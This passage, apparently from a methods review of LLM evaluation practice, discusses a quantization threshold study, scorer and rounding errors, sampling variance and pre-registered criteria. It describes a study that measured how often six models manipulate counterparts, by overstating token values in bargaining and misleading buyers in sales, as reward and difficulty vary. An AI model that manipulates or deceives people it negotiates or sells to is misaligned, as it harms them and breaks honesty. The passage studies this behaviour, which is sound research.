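Prejzner concludes that the location of the largest drop is a property of quantization and not of any one model. Three models give limited support for this, especially when two are related. If the drop were equally likely to fall in any of the five gaps, three independent models would agree 4% of the time, and two would agree 20%. The plan required a model to pass half of 15 easy tasks at 8-bit before Prejzner ran the full curve. PLLuM passed only six, but Prejzner ran it anyway with the remaining computing budget and disclosed this. The drop within PLLuM is still informative, but its low score makes other changes hard to see.

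#### Different ways of failing

The models failed differently at 2-bit, even though their thresholds matched. A typical failed run took four steps and 9,139 tokens for the 7B model, but one step and about 1,500 tokens for Bielik 11B. In 37 of its 64 failures, Bielik 11B gave a well-formed final answer at the first step without using any tool, and all but one of those answers stated invented weather data or an invented action. PLLuM mostly chose wrong values or wrong sequences of calls, as it did at higher precisions.

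These differences matter for catching failures. A limit on the number of steps might stop the 7B model's long runs but would not catch a made-up answer at the first step. The differences also mean that the shared threshold is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

#### The threshold that came from rounding

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the threshold appeared one step higher, between 4-bit and 3-bit, with a *p*-value of 0.0215. Some correct answers had decimals, such as 7.76, and the scoring program required an exact match, so a model that did the calculation properly could still fail if it rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place. This affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures.

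Prejzner changed the tasks so that rounding an intermediate result no longer changed the answer, then checked that exact and rounded solutions passed and a wrong one failed. On the corrected tasks, the 7B model's scores at 4-bit and 3-bit did not differ significantly, and Bielik 11B scored higher at 3-bit than at 4-bit. The earlier *p*-value, which becomes 0.11 with the same correction, was also weak evidence for the location of a threshold.

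#### What sampling does to the conclusion

The main results come from one run per task at temperature zero. Prejzner also ran Bielik 11B at temperature 0.7 with three sampling seeds, at 8-bit and 3-bit only. The table gives the number of tasks passed out of 67.

| Precision | Temperature zero | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 54 | 8 | 49 | 48 |
| 3-bit | 48 | 13 | 43 | 51 |

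With seed 1, the 8-bit model did almost as badly as the 2-bit model had at temperature zero, when the 2-bit model passed three tasks. A researcher who happened to use seed 1 at 8-bit and seed 2 at 3-bit would conclude that compression raised the pass rate from 12% to 64%. Many of the seed 1 failures involved badly formatted tool calls, but counting failures that had only format errors as passes raised the scores to just 22 and 30.

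This limits the conclusion to temperature zero. Prejzner never resampled the 2-bit version, so nobody knows how large the drop is at temperature 0.7, or how often the other two models collapse at that temperature. One bad seed in three is compatible with a true rate of bad seeds from about 1% to 91%. Prejzner's advice never to run these models below 3 bits for such tasks is still sensible, but the results don't show that 3 bits is safe at every temperature.

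Prejzner treats the unstable scores as a reason to measure at temperature zero. That makes a comparison easier to repeat, but it hides variation that users would see at other temperatures. A better replication would run all three models at 3-bit and 2-bit precision with many seeds, and report the share of collapsed runs as well as the average.

### A paraphrase check with criteria set in advance

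Prejzner varied the model, while Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) varied the wording in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* and wrote down how much change they would accept. Their main study measured manipulation by six models in several settings. It varied the reward for success, the difficulty of succeeding honestly, and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. For each factor, they calculated a slope that measures how strongly manipulation responds to it. They did not look for a threshold, but a researcher could check a switch point in the same way.

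The reward had the largest slope in a bargaining task, where a model could overstate how much it valued some tokens, while difficulty had the largest slope in a sales task, where a model could mislead a buyer about a product. Zaman and colleagues wrote two new versions of every instruction, one formal and one conversational, and checked that neither mentioned rewards or penalties. They set three criteria before running the new versions.

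| Criterion | Required | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: reward slope divided by instruction slope | at least 1.15 for every version | 2.83 overall |
| Sales: difficulty slope divided by instruction slope | at least 1.65 for every version | 2.80 overall |
| Each task: largest instruction slope divided by smallest | at most 4 | 1.21 and 1.19 |

All three criteria held, and the slopes were close together (0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in bargaining). This is good evidence that the effect of the instructions did not depend on one phrase in either task.

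The criteria were lenient. The first two required ratios about half as large as those in the main study, and the third would have allowed one wording to have four times the effect of another. The first two also set no upper limit on the ratios. The new runs used a single level of reward and difficulty, so they could not measure the reward and difficulty slopes again, and the reported ratios match the old slopes divided by the new instruction slopes. A paraphrase that made the instructions useless would therefore have raised the ratios and easily passed the first two criteria, and only the third could have detected the problem.

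Requiring the new slopes to be similar in size to the published ones would have been a harder test. Zaman and colleagues say that the new slopes were within 20% of the main results. The combined slope for sales was 0.031, 19% higher than the published 0.026, but the slope for bargaining was 0.088, 21% lower than the published 0.112. Missing 20% by so little is trivial in practice, but if 20% had been the preset margin, the result would have been much closer than the table suggests.

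Counting passes can mislead. Zaman and colleagues pre-registered a prediction that, in a sixth task about sorting email, the instructions would matter more than difficulty for at least four of the six models. This held for five, but one of them was GPT-5.5, whose two slopes were 0.007 and 0.004, both close to zero. Requiring a minimum difference between the slopes would have excluded that pass. They also published their failed predictions, including several about how much manipulation would change when it was banned or permitted.

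### When the plan fixes a bad instrument in place

A pre-registered plan may preserve a mistake. If Prejzner had registered the first scoring rule and followed the plan exactly, the confirmed threshold would have been wrong (between 4-bit and 3-bit), and the dated plan would have made it look more trustworthy.

It is best to pilot the experiment on separate data, such as other tasks, wordings or seeds, before fixing the plan. The pilot lets the researcher read raw responses, run the known-answer checks, see whether the levels reach both ends of the curve, and estimate how much results vary between wordings. The researcher then fixes the plan and collects new data for the test. Pilot responses should not count in the final result, because the researcher may have chosen the levels and scoring rules to suit them.

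*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* shows the value of checking a measurement program before using it to compare results. People labelled complete records of model runs by hand, without knowing which prompt had produced them. When the researchers compared these labels with the program's output, they found that the program misread passing tests in one output format. They fixed the error before comparing the prompts, so they could not have chosen the correction to favour a result.

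A pilot will not catch every problem. After the decisive runs had begun, Prejzner noticed that the scorer rejected correct answers given as numbers instead of text. Prejzner left the scorer unchanged and published both the original and corrected rates, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results. On one set of ten arithmetic tasks, the 8-bit Bielik 11B passed two under the original rule and nine after the correction.

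The plan can also state when to abandon an instrument. Zaman and colleagues required one of their secondary scorers to agree with human labels at least 85% of the time. It agreed on 20 of 26 examples (77%), so they dropped it. A cutoff like this needs enough examples to be reliable. Agreement on 20 of 26 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 91%, so a scorer whose true rate met the 85% requirement could have failed by chance.

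Changes to a registered plan are acceptable if readers can see when each change happened and what it affected. *Conduct Under Pressure* made three changes to its panel of models. Two came before any responses were coded. The third came after scoring and removed a model that was not part of any company comparison, so it changed no result. A late change that moved a threshold from one bracket to another would need a new batch of data.
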